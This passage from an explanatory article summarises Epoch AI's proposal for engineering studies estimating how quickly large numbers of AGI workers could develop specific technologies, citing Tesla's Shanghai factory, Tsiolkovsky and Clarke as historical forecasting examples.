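The record of today's coding tools may also understate what an AGI could do for production. A software company can copy its product for almost nothing, so people don't need ten programs that do the same thing, and additional releases may find no users. But a second steelworks doubles the output of steel, which a growing industry can use. Delays in software releases also come largely from people, who still do the parts of the job that coding tools can't. An AGI could by definition replace them, so the tools' record is little evidence of what it would achieve.

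Better evidence would come from measuring how many hours of human work go into building a robot, how fast that number is falling, and how long a factory with few workers takes to equip another like it. Binder notes that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days with human crews, which suggests that much of the usual one to two years could be cut. But this is one factory, and it relied on suppliers all over the world, so its construction time doesn't show how fast those suppliers could have doubled.

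### How long would an army of AIs need?

Epoch AI thinks researchers have spent too much time on how clever AIs might become and too little on how hard particular technologies are to build. Growth figures don't show how hard they are, because we could know that an economy had grown a hundredfold and still not know whether anyone had built nanotechnology or reached another star. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, but this proves only that something physical can multiply that fast.

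Epoch proposes engineering studies in three steps. Researchers would choose one technology and define it exactly. They would state their assumptions about the AI, such as the number of AI workers, how fast they think and what robots they control. Then they would estimate how long these workers would take, and repeat the estimate under different assumptions.

People have sometimes done the engineering half of this very well. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space and gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch admits that it picked successes and that the record would look worse if we could see all the failures.

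It also answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a study showed that a billion AIs as good as today's best experts could build a technology in three years, smarter AIs presumably could too. If the expert-level AIs got stuck, the study would at least show where, and people could argue about whether more intelligence would help.

Binder's solar study, the only public example Epoch could think of, estimates how fast a finished design could multiply. It doesn't estimate how long the AIs would need to develop a perovskite panel that survives a year outdoors and a factory that can make it without people.
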